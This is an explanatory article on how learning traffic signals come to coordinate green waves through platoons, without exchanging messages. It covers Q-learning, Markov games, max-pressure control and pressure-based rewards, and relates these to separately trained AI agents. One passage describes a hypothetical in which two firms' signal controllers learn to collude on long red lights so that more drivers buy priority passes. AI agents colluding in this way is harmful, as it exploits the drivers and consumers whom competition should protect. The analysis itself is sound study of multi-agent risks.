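# Coordination among learning traffic signals and what it suggests about separately trained AI agents that share an environment

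## Traffic signals as learning agents

Traffic signals let vehicles whose paths cross use a junction at different times. The simplest signals run on a fixed timetable, while adaptive signals change their timing with the traffic that sensors measure. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, report that two early adaptive systems, SCOOT and SCATS, operate in hundreds of cities. In newer research, signals learn their timing by trial and error, usually in a computer simulation. When several such signals share a road network, their green lights can become coordinated even though no central computer arranges it and the signals exchange no messages.

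Different companies train AI agents separately, and the agents then meet in a market, on a road or in using a shared resource. Would their behaviour become coordinated, as the signals' does, and who would benefit if it did? The answer depends largely on how the agents learned and from what, and a road junction is a simple setting in which to study both.

### The junction and its neighbours

A *movement* is one route through a junction, from an incoming lane to an outgoing one. A *phase* is a set of movements that the signal lets through at the same time. In *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), phases contain only movements that do not conflict. Where a north–south road crosses a west–east road and no traffic turns, the signal needs two phases, one for each road. While one road has green, vehicles on the other form a queue. When the light changes,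 the queue drains and its vehicles travel on together as a *platoon*, which a glossary from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes as a faster-moving line of vehicles.

When a signal changes phase, it shows a yellow light and then an all-red interval. Wei and colleagues put these at 3 to 6 seconds, and for most of that time no traffic moves through the junction. A signal therefore has to switch rarely enough to avoid wasting green time but often enough to keep a long queue from building up on the red side.

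The first junction groups vehicles into platoons, so a second junction further along the road receives its traffic in bunches. The key setting there is the *offset*, the delay between the greens of the two junctions. The classical rule in Wei and colleagues' survey sets it equal to the travel time, Δt = L/v, where L is the length of the road between the junctions and v is the expected speed. For 500 metres at 50 km/h this gives 36 seconds. If both signals repeat their phases with the same period, each platoon then arrives on green, and a row of junctions timed this way produces a *green wave*. The rule sets the timing for one direction only. Platoons going the other way also need 36 seconds, so they meet the matching green only if the period divides evenly into 72 seconds. In FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, three settings determine how a coordinated signal runs: the offset, the cycle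 length (the time for one full round of phases) and the split (each phase's share of the cycle).

The second junction can also affect the first. If the queue at the second junction fills the road between them, it blocks the first junction, and cars there cannot get through even on a green light. Traffic engineers call this *spillback*.

### One junction that learns

Reinforcement learning is a method in which an *agent*, here the program that controls one signal, tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical score. Song, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, use about the simplest version possible for traffic. Every 17 seconds the controller either keeps the current phase for another 17 seconds or switches, which costs 2 seconds of amber and leaves 15 seconds of green for the other road.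 The elements are these:

- the *observation* o, in the plainest case the two queues and the current phase (Song and colleagues use the density of traffic on the incoming lanes);
- the *action* a, keep or switch;
- the *reward* r = −(q₁ + q₂), minus the number of vehicles waiting on the two roads;
- the *policy* π(a | o), which gives the probability of each action for each observation.

The agent learns by changing π to raise the expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return includes later rewards because switching the signal makes traffic slightly worse at first, during the amber, and improves it only as the other queue drains.

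Rewarding short queues gives a traffic signal immediate feedback, although drivers care about travel time. Wei and colleagues point out that travel time makes a poor reward because it is known only when a vehicle finishes its trip, by which time many actions at many junctions have affected it.

The oldest way to learn a policy in this setting, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry Q(o, a) for every pair of observation and action. The entry estimates the return that follows from taking a after observing o. After each step the program moves the entry a little towards what actually happened:

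Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here o′ is the next observation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the entry for "keep" is −50, the reward is −10, the best entry for the next observation is −40, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. This step gives an estimate of −10 + 0.9 × (−40) = −46, slightly better than expected, so the entry rises to −49.6. Over many thousands of steps, the entries come to reflect which action is better. The program usually takes that action but occasionally chooses at random, so that it keeps gathering evidence about the other. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020) train signals this way in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, with a minimum green of 10 seconds, a maximum of 50, and a reward equal to the reduction in accumulated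 waiting time. Newer work, including Song and colleagues', mostly replaces the table with a neural network.

Nothing in this set-up refers to another junction. The controller's observation, action and reward all concern its own stop lines.

### Several junctions on one network

Researchers usually model n signals on one network as a *Markov game*, or stochastic game. The state s covers every vehicle and light on the network. Each signal i has its own actions aᵢ, reward rᵢ and observation oᵢ, which is only a part of s. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the probability of the next state s′. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) stresses that the next state depends on the actions of all agents, while each agent's policy can depend only on what that agent observes.

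The restriction to oᵢ, known as *partial observation*, can be severe. A detector at the stop line registers an empty lane both when the road behind it is clear and when a platoon of cars is ten seconds away, even though the best action differs. *CROSS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on detectors that reach back 50 metres, so cars queued beyond that distance add nothing to the penalty.

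*CoordLight* (2026) writes the joint policy of all signals as a product:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

The product form means that, given their observations, the signals choose independently of one another. Any coordination between their greens must therefore come from chance, from something the detectors picked up from the road, or from training that shaped the policies to suit each other.

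Many traffic papers call the same model a *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In the strict form, all agents receive one common reward, as in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). *CoordLight* uses the name but rewards each junction separately, as do Chen and colleagues. A signal with its own reward can do well by pushing its queue onto the next junction, so the name does not show that the signals have a common goal.

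### Four ways to train the signals

The most direct arrangement is for one central controller to receive the state of the whole network and set every light. Song and colleagues use a controller of this kind, with a reward equal to minus the total queue on the network. This approach is hard to scale because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of junctions. With two actions per junction, n junctions have 2ⁿ joint actions, which is 1,024 for ten junctions and more than a billion for thirty. Chu and colleagues add that gathering every measurement in one place causes delays and failures, and *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) warns that a fault at the centre can disrupt large parts of a network.

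Central training with local execution uses a central component only while the signals learn. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), for example, a central *critic* receives a summary of the whole network. The critic is a program that grades the signals' choices by estimating how good a situation is. After training, the designers remove it, and each signal acts on its own observation. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), central training with local execution is now the dominant approach to learning with many agents. It is weak evidence that coordination can arise without anyone arranging it, because information about the whole network helped to form the signals' policies, even though the signals exchange no messages in use.

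*Independent learners* have no central component. Each signal learns from its own observations and reward and treats all other signals as part of its surroundings. For example, each of the 16 signals in Alegre and colleagues' study updates its own Q-table using only its own experience. Decentralised learners can still communicate. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes a scheme in which neighbouring junctions send each other summaries of what they have learned.

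With *parameter sharing*, every signal runs the same policy. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) describes it as a single neural network that learns from the experience of all the agents. The signals still act differently, because their queues differ. The method saves training time, and Chen and colleagues find that most existing research on learning signals uses it. It can also be combined with central training, as in the scheme with the removable critic. A signal trained this way has only had neighbours that respond to a queue exactly as it does.

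### When the surroundings learn too

The mathematics that guarantees success for a single learner assumes *stationary* surroundings: the same action in the same state must always lead to the same spread of outcomes. Neighbours that learn break this assumption. Take two junctions, and look at the road from the second one. The transition rule that it faces is

P₂(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | o₁) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

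where the sum runs over the actions a₁ of the first junction. The physics in P stays fixed. But the first junction's policy π₁ sits inside the formula, and every time that policy changes, the second junction faces a different world. Suppose the second signal has learned to turn green 36 seconds after the first. If the first then learns to hold its green for longer, platoons arrive longer and less often, and the second signal's estimates describe a traffic pattern that no longer exists. Its response changes the queues on the road between them, and through spillback these can reach the first signal again.

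This change differs from ordinary noise, which a learner can average away. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to the structured learning of the other agents. An independent learner treats its surroundings as stationary, and the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that its learning may then never settle, except in a few special cases. Ding and Pournaras draw a contrast with federated learning, in which separate sites train a common model on their own data. Each signal's progress on a road network changes what its neighbours have to learn from, whereas one site's progress in federated learning leaves the other sites' data unchanged.

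Changing surroundings can also be useful. As one signal adjusts, its neighbour can adjust in response, and the two policies can adapt to each other. This happens only if the signals learn in the same place at the same time.

### Side by side, or separately trained

Agents are *learning side by side* when they adapt at the same time in the same environment, each with its own learning process. Independent learners on one simulated road network fit this definition. Signals that share parameters, which are more common in the traffic literature, fit it only in part, because they train together but through a single learning process. *Separately trained* agents are trained without each other and first interact once deployed.

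The field's vocabulary blurs the difference. An "independent learner" in a traffic paper has usually trained entirely alongside the same neighbours it will have in use. Hayler and colleagues use "independently trained" to mean policies that have never interacted. They call the task such agents face *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents must work together without prior communication or any chance to adapt. The matching test is *cross-play*, which puts together agents from different training runs. It is demanding because agents that train jointly adapt to one another's habits. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that they may fail even with partners trained by the same algorithm, if the partners' training run began from a different random seed (the number that determines the run's random events).

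Cross-play between traffic signals would occur if a city bought controllers for adjacent junctions from two different firms, each of which had trained its product in its own simulator, and connected them without further training. Most signal studies do not test this situation.

AI agents, on the other hand, ordinarily have to deal with agents they did not train with. Hayler and colleagues give the example of driverless cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which share the same streets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents working for different owners may not have trained together, and must then rely on experience with other partners. But if separately trained agents keep learning after they meet, they are learning side by side from then on, and the evidence from traffic signals fits their situation more closely.

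### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

*Coordination* means choices that fit together, whether or not anyone intended it and regardless of who benefits. Two signals coordinate when the second turns green just as the platoon of cars released by the first arrives. Neither signal has to give anything up, since each may have found the timing that keeps its own queue short.

*Cooperation* is behaviour that raises a group's joint result, even if it sometimes makes the one who acts worse off. In Ding and Pournaras's traffic example, a junction may have to accept temporary delays after an accident or a surge in demand so that the whole corridor can recover. A signal that holds vehicles back while the road ahead clears lets its own queue grow, which lowers its reward if that reward is purely local.

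*Collusion* is coordination that benefits the agents but harms others whom competition between the agents, or some rule, should protect. Some definitions are stricter. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists secret agreement and intention among the usual elements, along with mutual benefit that harms someone else. Hammond and colleagues doubt that intent is a workable condition for basic systems such as trading algorithms, and the same doubt applies to a program that switches traffic lights.

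A traffic example has to be hypothetical. Suppose two firms each run the signals on one of two parallel roads into a town, and each sells passes for a priority lane. Long red lights in the ordinary lanes lead more drivers to buy passes. If only one firm's signals hold long reds, drivers take the other road, so competition keeps the waits short. If both controllers learn to hold long reds, drivers can't avoid the wait by switching roads and both firms earn more, much as when pricing algorithms settle on high prices. A green wave that makes side-street drivers wait longer is different because competition between the signals was never supposed to protect those drivers. Unless the timing breaks a rule made for their benefit, it is coordination that leaves bystanders worse off.

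## How green waves form without messages

Every change of a traffic light alters the traffic that reaches the next junction. During red, no cars cross the stop line. After the change to green the queue drains at a steady rate, and once it has gone, cars pass at the rate at which they arrive. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, build a traffic model from these three states. For two junctions joined by a road of length L, it implies that

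A₂(t) = α D₁(t − L/v),

where D₁ is the rate at which cars leave junction 1, α is the share of them that take the road to junction 2, and A₂ is the rate at which those cars arrive there. The departures start and stop with the first signal. The arrivals at junction 2 therefore repeat the first signal's greens and reds, delayed by the travel time, and a detector there picks up the pattern without any message from junction 1.

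Suppose ten cars wait at junction 1, and junction 2 is 500 metres further on, which takes 36 seconds to drive at 50 km/h. Lämmer and Helbing assume that one car per lane leaves every two seconds, so the queue takes 20 seconds to drain. Junction 2 receives none of these cars for the first 36 seconds after junction 1 turns green, then all ten over the next 20 seconds. If its controller serves the road with the larger demand, it gives the side street a green during the gap and turns the main road green for the platoon. The main road's green at junction 2 then follows the one at junction 1 by roughly the travel time, although the controller's program contains no offset. The same thing happens at a third junction when the platoon arrives from the second.

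How smooth the wave is depends on what the detectors register. If the controller counts only stopped cars, the front of the platoon has to brake and form a queue before the light changes. The greens still follow one another down the road, but every platoon stops at every junction. Cars can pass without stopping only if the controller registers them while they are still moving. Song and colleagues' controllers can do this in principle, because they measure lane density, which includes moving cars. Their reward also favours an early switch, since a platoon that meets a green light adds nothing to the queue.

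### From three junctions to thirteen

Song and colleagues simulate a main road crossed by equally spaced side roads, with one lane in each direction and no turning. Cars enter at random times. On a road with three junctions, they compare a central controller, a fully decentralised version with independent learners, a version whose learners share parameters, and MaxPressure, a fixed rule that chooses phases by comparing queues. The first three learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training a neural-network policy. The central controller's reward covers the whole network, while in the other two learning versions each junction's reward depends only on its own queues.

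Training consisted of 500 simulations of 10,000 seconds each, all at a single level of demand. That level was 700 cars per hour from each direction, which is close to the most that MaxPressure can handle. Song and colleagues then varied the demand and recorded which combinations of main-road and side-road traffic each controller could serve without its queues growing indefinitely. They call these combinations the controller's *capacity region*. Average travel time means little outside this region because it keeps rising for as long as the simulation runs.

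The three learning controllers had substantially larger capacity regions than MaxPressure. MaxPressure performed worst when main-road traffic was heavy, which Song and colleagues explain by the number of signals that each main-road car has to pass. At demands that all three learning controllers could serve, the central controller always had the shortest travel times. The fully decentralised one was only slightly slower, although none of its junctions received information about the others. The parameter-sharing controller fell behind as main-road traffic grew. Its single policy had to serve both the end junctions, where traffic enters from outside, and the middle junction, whose main-road traffic has already passed another signal.

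Junctions could produce good travel times without coordinating, if each managed its own queues well. A second experiment provides more direct evidence of coordination. Song and colleagues copied the shared policy, without further training, to every junction on a 13-junction road. They sent 800 cars per hour along the main road in one direction and none in the other, with 100 per hour each way on every side road. They then varied the spacing of the junctions from 200 to 2,000 metres and measured the share of main-road cars that drove the whole length without stopping.

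The share rose with the spacing to a peak of about 0.57 at 700 metres, then fell to about 0.43 at very long spacings. With a single junction, 0.93 of the cars passed without stopping, so if 13 junctions were independent, the share would be 0.93¹³, or about 0.39. The last column below gives the average chance of stopping at any one junction, calculated from the thirteenth root of each share.

| Main road | Share of cars that never stop | Implied chance of stopping per junction |
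|---|---|---|
| 13 junctions, 700 m apart | 0.57 | 4.2% |
| 13 junctions, very far apart | 0.43 | 6.3% |
| 13 unrelated junctions (calculated) | 0.39 | 7.0% |

At long spacings the junctions behave almost as if they were unrelated, presumably because platoons spread out on the way. At 700 metres the chance of a stop is about a third lower. The controllers were not learning during this test, and the policy and demand were the same at every spacing, so the difference must come from the road itself, through either how traffic arrives or how the controllers register it. Song and colleagues favour the first explanation, in which platoons passing through successive junctions link the otherwise independent controllers.

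How the controllers measure traffic could also matter. If they average density over the whole lane, ten cars produce a reading five times as high on a 200-metre road as on a 1,000-metre road. The same policy would then treat the same platoon differently at different spacings, whether or not it arrived at a good time. Shuffling the gaps between cars on each link while keeping the spacing at 700 metres could separate the two explanations, because it would break up the platoons without changing the average flow. Song and colleagues do not report such a test or the offsets between successive greens.

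The result is preliminary in other ways too. An extended conference abstract reports it as an initial finding. Traffic on the main road ran in only one direction, so the controllers never had to reconcile two opposing waves, which is the hard part of timing a two-way street. The side roads were nearly empty, so even a lone junction rarely stopped a main-road car. Song and colleagues suggest that the controllers come close to a theoretical optimum, but they don't calculate one for this road, and 43 percent of the cars still stopped at least once.

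The main limit of this evidence for separately trained agents is that all 13 junctions ran the same policy, which had learned on a road full of platoons released by its own copies. The fully decentralised controllers, which used three different policies, would be a better model of separate agents, but Song and colleagues report only their capacity and travel times.

### Does the 17-second clock explain the peak?

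All the junctions in these simulations decide at the same moments, once every 17 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 700 metres in 50.4 seconds, and three decision slots last 51 seconds. A platoon that leaves at the start of a slot therefore reaches the next junction just before the controllers make a new decision. The peak at 700 metres might result from the simulation's decision timing.

If the clock caused the peak, the share of non-stop cars should also peak at other spacings where the travel time is a whole number of slots, such as 472 metres (two slots) and 944 metres (four slots). Song and colleagues describe only a rise to the peak at 700 metres, and they report no clean relationship between spacing and signal period, which they attribute to random effects in the simulation. The near match between 700 metres and three slots may be a coincidence. Changing the slot length would test this.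 With 20-second slots, a peak caused by the clock should move to about 833 metres, while one caused by the platoons alone should stay at roughly 700 metres.

### Learners with more than local information

In an older paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) similarly report that a green wave "emerges naturally" on a simulated grid of 5 by 10 junctions, but a single learner controlled the entire grid. Its input was the length of every queue and the state of every light, its output set all the lights, and its reward was minus the sum of the squared queue lengths over the whole network. The green wave was emergent in the sense that nobody had programmed it. The result shows that a central planner can discover coordinated timing, but it does not establish whether separate controllers would. Liu and colleagues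 leave multi-agent methods to future work.

They also define the term differently. All the lights along an avenue change simultaneously once the difference between the avenue's queue and the cross streets' queues reaches a critical value. They prove that this policy is optimal in a simplified model, by treating the whole row of junctions as one large junction. But cars on a real road take time to travel between junctions. If the junctions are 500 metres apart, a car that sets off when the lights turn green reaches the next junction 36 seconds later and the one after that 72 seconds after setting off, so it gets through only if the greens are long.

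Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the classical green wave in *VissimRL*. They trained three signals, 300 metres apart, in Vissim, a commercial simulator that models driver behaviour in detail. At 50 km/h the ideal offset is 21.6 seconds, and at the moment they examined, the first two signals had an offset of 20 seconds. The main road had 23 seconds of green and 17 of red, so the offset was half of the 40-second cycle. That makes the delay the same in both directions, and the greens lined up both ways. Each signal chose its own action but received the observations of all three junctions, so it could adjust directly to a neighbour's light before any platoon had arrived.

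Learners that rely on their own observations can miss a good green wave. On a four-junction road, *Green Wave Coordination For Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tréca, Zargayouna and colleagues, 2022) compared independent learners with learners that had to keep to fixed green-wave offsets and could choose only how to divide each 60-second cycle between the two roads. In normal traffic, the fixed offsets led to less waiting and less variable results. The independent learners could have settled on similar timing but evidently found nothing as good. In saturated traffic, the fixed offsets did much worse than independent learning, because a green wave works only while the road ahead is clear. Platoons give independent learners the information they need to coordinate, but the learners do not always make full use of it.

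### What fixed rules achieve

Coordination through platoons predates deep learning and doesn't require learning. *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (Gershenson, 2005) studied signals that follow one counting rule. At each time step, a signal adds the number of cars approaching its red light, moving or stopped, to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, 41 in this study, the light turns green and the count starts again.

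The rule both creates platoons and lets them through. Junctions on Gershenson's grid lie about 16 car lengths apart, and a car covers one length per step. A lone car brings the total only to 16 by the time it arrives, so it has to wait, and other cars catch up with it. Three cars travelling together bring the total to 42 after 14 steps, just before they reach the junction, and drive through without stopping. Two refinements keep the lights from changing too often and from splitting a passing platoon. Gershenson says the signals coordinate "stigmergically". The term comes from the study of social insects, which coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings, as the signals do through groups of cars.

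Gershenson tested the rule on a grid of ten by ten streets with traffic in four directions, where cars had a 10 percent chance of turning at each junction. Compared with signals on fixed timetables, the version with both refinements raised average speed by about 30 percent, halved the number of stopped cars and cut waiting times to about a seventh. In a simpler simulation, the signals could eventually coordinate so well that no car had to stop. Platoons that had to wait fell back relative to the unobstructed ones until no two platoons got in each other's way. The pattern formed again when he reset the lights. However, it disappeared when he allowed cars to turn or when he separated the grid's opposite edges, which had been joined so that the same platoons circulated forever.

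In one of Gershenson's comparisons, a rule that changed the light once three stopped cars were waiting did better than fixed timetables in most conditions, but worse than the best counting rules. He attributes the gap to cars having to stop before they can change the light. With the plain counting rule, the count reached the threshold so quickly at high densities that the lights switched constantly, and traffic moved more slowly than with randomly timed signals.

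Later versions added protection against spillback. *Modeling self-organizing traffic lights with elementary cellular automata* (2009) gives six local rules. One turns a green light red when cars have stopped just beyond it, and another turns the lights red for both roads when both are blocked ahead. In a companion paper, *Self-organizing urban transportation systems* (2009), signals with such rules let sparse traffic flow freely in all four directions, while a fixed green wave allowed this in only two. The review *Self-Organization in Traffic Lights* (2017) cites simulations from Belgium in which a self-organising controller outperformed a green-wave controller.

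Lämmer and Helbing make the anticipation of platoons explicit. Their controller uses a count of the cars entering each road to predict when they will reach the stop line. It gives the green to the road with the highest priority

π = n̂ / (τ + ĝ),

where τ is the time that the change of lights still needs, ĝ is the green time needed to clear the road's queue, and n̂ is the number of cars that would get through in that time. A further term in the denominator, omitted here, penalises interrupting a road that already has green. The priority is thus the average number of cars served per second. Suppose four cars wait at a red light, the change takes 5 seconds and one car can leave every two seconds. Then ĝ is 8 seconds and π is 4/13, or 0.31. Now a platoon of ten cars comes within 13 seconds of the stop line. It will arrive just as the queue has cleared, so n̂ jumps to 14, ĝ to 28 seconds, and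 π to 14/33, or 0.42. If that exceeds the other road's priority, the light begins to change, and the platoon passes without braking.

In a simulated network of 9 by 9 junctions with irregular road lengths, the signals developed a shared rhythm. The times between successive greens for the same traffic stream clustered at multiples of about 18 seconds, although no junction had an 18-second cycle. Queues were considerably shorter than with fixed-time signals, but those signals had random offsets, so the comparison does not show that the rule beats a well-designed green wave.

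The same coupling can also make traffic worse. Lämmer and Helbing describe two junctions that each keep a light green until the queue has gone. Each works well alone, but when roads in both directions connect them, their queues grow without limit under the same inflow. Each junction keeps serving a road whose queue has already cleared while holding back cars that the other junction could be serving. Their own priority rule has a related weakness. At a single busy junction, it favoured the wide main road so strongly that the side-street queues grew out of control once traffic exceeded about 60 percent of the theoretical maximum. They therefore added a second rule that gives a road priority once its queue becomes critical. Alone, this rule always did worse than a fixed timetable, but the two rules together did better than the timetable at every level of traffic.

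Song and colleagues trained their controllers at one level of demand, and the capacity regions show that they coped with many. This is evidence against Gershenson's expectation that signals trained by reinforcement learning would work well only at the traffic density they had been trained on. With learning, nobody has to choose the threshold or the priority formula that the fixed rules use. Coordination needs only controllers that respond to approaching traffic, which each can do without representing its neighbours. So when agents in some other shared environment act in step, that alone is no evidence that they have learned to coordinate, let alone agreed to.

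### Choosing a direction

Signals on a two-way road usually cannot give both directions a green wave, so they have to favour the same direction. Bazzan (2005), in *A Distributed Approach for Coordination of Traffic Signal Agents*, treats this choice as a game between neighbours. Ten junctions on a main road each choose between two preset signal plans, one timed for westbound traffic and one for eastbound. When westbound traffic is heavier, two neighbours receive 2 points each if both choose the westbound plan, 1 point each if both choose the eastbound plan, and nothing if they differ.

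Each junction has access to its own points but not to its neighbours' choices. From time to time, it resets the probability of each plan in proportion to the points that plan has earned, with more weight on recent results. With this procedure, taken from evolutionary game theory, the junctions settled on the better plan in most runs. The outcome was much the same with 35 junctions as with 10. Random local disturbances, such as a burst of cars from a side street, slowed coordination.

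The junctions exchange no messages, but their points carry information about the whole road. The simulation gives more points for whichever plan suits the overall traffic, and it also gives neighbours points for matching plans. Bazzan assumes that matching plans improve the traffic. This is reasonable for such a road, but it means the incentive to coordinate is built into the simulation. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, by contrast, a decentralised junction's reward depends only on its own queues, so good timing can benefit it only through its effect on the traffic.

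Bazzan's junctions could also coordinate on the wrong plan. If they updated their probabilities too often, before gathering enough evidence, they sometimes settled on the eastbound plan while westbound traffic was heavier. A junction in the middle of the road then earns 1 point from each of its two neighbours. If it alone changes to the better plan, it earns nothing, so it has no reason to change unless its neighbours do too. Bazzan found that such a mistake could last a long time unless a traffic manager intervened. In a later survey, *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022), she reports that the method outperformed a classical centralised approach on a main road.

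## When a local reward serves the whole network

A signal that keeps its own queues short often helps its neighbours, because vehicles that clear a queue in one go travel on as a compact platoon. It can also harm them by adding to the queue on the next road. Iwase, Stein and colleagues warn in *A Polynomial-time Decentralised Algorithm for Coordinated Management of Multiple Intersections* that optimising one junction at a time can cause *negative externalities* on the network, costs that fall on someone other than whoever causes them.

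### A road that holds twenty cars

Suppose the main road from junction A to junction B holds 20 cars. In each cycle, A sends 10 cars and B clears 6, so the queue at B grows by 4 and fills the road after five cycles. From then on, only 6 spaces open up per cycle, so only 6 cars can leave A on the main road and the green time meant for the other 4 is wasted. This effect, called spillback, is worse when cars stop inside junction A and block its side street too.

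A could instead send only 6 main-road cars per cycle from the start and give the spare green time to its side street. Suppose this lets 3 more side-street cars through per cycle, and both roads into A have long queues throughout the rush hour. The table leaves out the side-street cars that A lets through under every plan.

| Plan at A | Cars served per cycle, cycles 1–5 | Cars served per cycle, from cycle 6 |
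|---|---|---|
| Always try to send 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Always send 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Send 10 until the road is full, then 6 | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

An agent that counts only the current cycle learns to send 10, since 10 is more than 9. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the losses after the fifth cycle. If γ is the discount factor per cycle, always sending 10 beats always sending 6 only when

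1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 3(γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + …),

which simplifies to γ⁵ < 1/4, or γ < 0.76. A reward based on queue lengths instead of cars served gives the same threshold.

The third plan is the best for A at any horizon, and A can learn it if its detectors show when the road is full. Over the first five cycles, A serves 50 cars instead of the 45 it would serve by holding back, so its own queues end up 5 cars shorter. B's queue ends up 20 cars longer, which leaves 15 more cars waiting in the network as a whole. The extra main-road cars have only moved from one queue to the next, while 15 side-street cars that could have crossed are still waiting. A longer horizon therefore stops A from wasting green time but not from filling the road, because B's queue is not part of A's reward.

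### Subtracting the queue ahead

The max-pressure rule takes account of the next queue without any learning. It comes from work on radio networks in the early 1990s, and *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) and a 2013 paper by Pravin Varaiya independently adapted it to traffic. For the movement from road l to road m, the pressure is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) x(m, p),

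where x(l, m) is the number of cars on l waiting to enter m. The sum runs over the roads p that cars can take after m, and r(m, p) is the share that takes each one. If all the cars on m go straight on, the sum is simply the queue on m. The controller then calculates the pressure of each phase φ,

P(φ) = Σ c(l, m) w(l, m),

over the movements that the phase lets through, where c(l, m) is the rate at which cars leave on green. The phase with the highest pressure gets the green.

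In the example, the road to B holds 16 cars after four cycles. Suppose 12 cars are waiting at A to enter it, while 5 wait on the side street with an empty road ahead. The main road's pressure is 12 − 16 = −4 and the side street's is 5 − 0 = 5, so the side street gets the green. A rule that served the longest queue would have chosen the main road and filled the road to B. A's controller needs a count of the cars on the road ahead to make this choice, but no message from B's controller.

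Varaiya proved that max pressure keeps queues bounded under any demand that some controller could serve with capacity to spare. The proof, which *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* gives in short form, tracks V, the sum of the squares of all queues on the network. Moving one car from a queue of x cars to a queue of y cars changes V by

(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2.

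V therefore falls fastest when cars move where the pressure x − y is highest. At A, letting one main-road car through would raise V by 10, while letting one side-street car through lowers it by 8. If the demand leaves capacity to spare, some mix of phases would reduce V on average whenever queues are long, and the max-pressure choice does at least as well as that mix. This gives the inequality

E[ V(t+1) − V(t) | X(t) ] ≤ k − ε |X(t)|,

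where X(t) lists all the queues, |X(t)| measures their overall size, and k and ε are positive constants. Once the queues are so long that ε|X(t)| exceeds k, V tends to shrink. Adding up the inequality over many steps shows that the long-run average of |X(t)| cannot exceed k/ε.

The guarantee is only that queues stay finite, not that delays are short. It also depends on a simplified model in which a car that leaves one queue joins the next at once, and every road can hold an unlimited number of cars. *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* makes the same assumption about storage. Unlimited storage rules out spillback, so the proof does not cover the case where A most needs to hold back. The model also leaves out the time lost when the lights change, which may help explain why MaxPressure served less demand than the learning controllers in the simulations by Song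 and colleagues.

*Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) proves that, on real roads, the rule can give green to cars that have nowhere to go. Suppose the main-road queue at A has grown to 30 cars and the road to B is full at 20. The main road's pressure is now 10 and the side street's is still 5, so A shows green to a queue that cannot move. Neither road into A empties, so congestion spreads upstream along both and, in the worst case, ends in deadlock.

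As a remedy, Gregoire and colleagues propose measuring pressure on a scale from 0 for an empty road to 1 for a full one, so that a movement into a full road can never have positive pressure. The simplest such scale would divide the number of cars by the road's capacity, but in light traffic an extra car would then count for more on a short road than on a long one. They instead use a curve that starts with the same slope on every road and steepens as the road fills. Li and Jabari's version gives more weight to cars near the junction. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, they proved stability for a network whose inner roads have limited storage, as long as queues on the entry roads have unlimited space.

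### Putting other queues into the reward

A learning signal can use the same idea if the designer puts it into the reward. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, set the reward of junction i to

rᵢ = − Σ | x(l)/x_max(l) − x(m)/x_max(m) |,

where the sum runs over the junction's movements, x is the number of cars on a lane and x_max is the most it can hold. When A sends cars towards a road that is already fuller than its own, the imbalance grows and A's reward falls. This happens well before the road is full.

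In one of their experiments, six signals learned to control heavy simulated traffic on a main road. The table shows average travel times as the researchers added elements one at a time.

| What the agents had | Steady traffic | Traffic with peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts on incoming lanes, with an older reward that mixes several measures | 233 s | 258 s |
| Also counts on outgoing lanes | 202 s | 281 s |
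| Also the positions of cars along the lanes | 200 s | 196 s |
| Pressure as the reward | 160 s | 185 s |

Changing only the reward cut travel time by 20 percent in steady traffic and by 6 percent in traffic with peaks. In traffic with peaks, better information made a much larger difference than the new reward. The older reward used more than a count of the junction's own queues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including the next road.

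With uniform one-way traffic and junctions about 300 metres apart, the pressure-trained signals learned offsets of roughly 30 seconds, which matched the travel time between junctions. Of the learning methods compared, only this one performed as well as a green wave calculated in advance.

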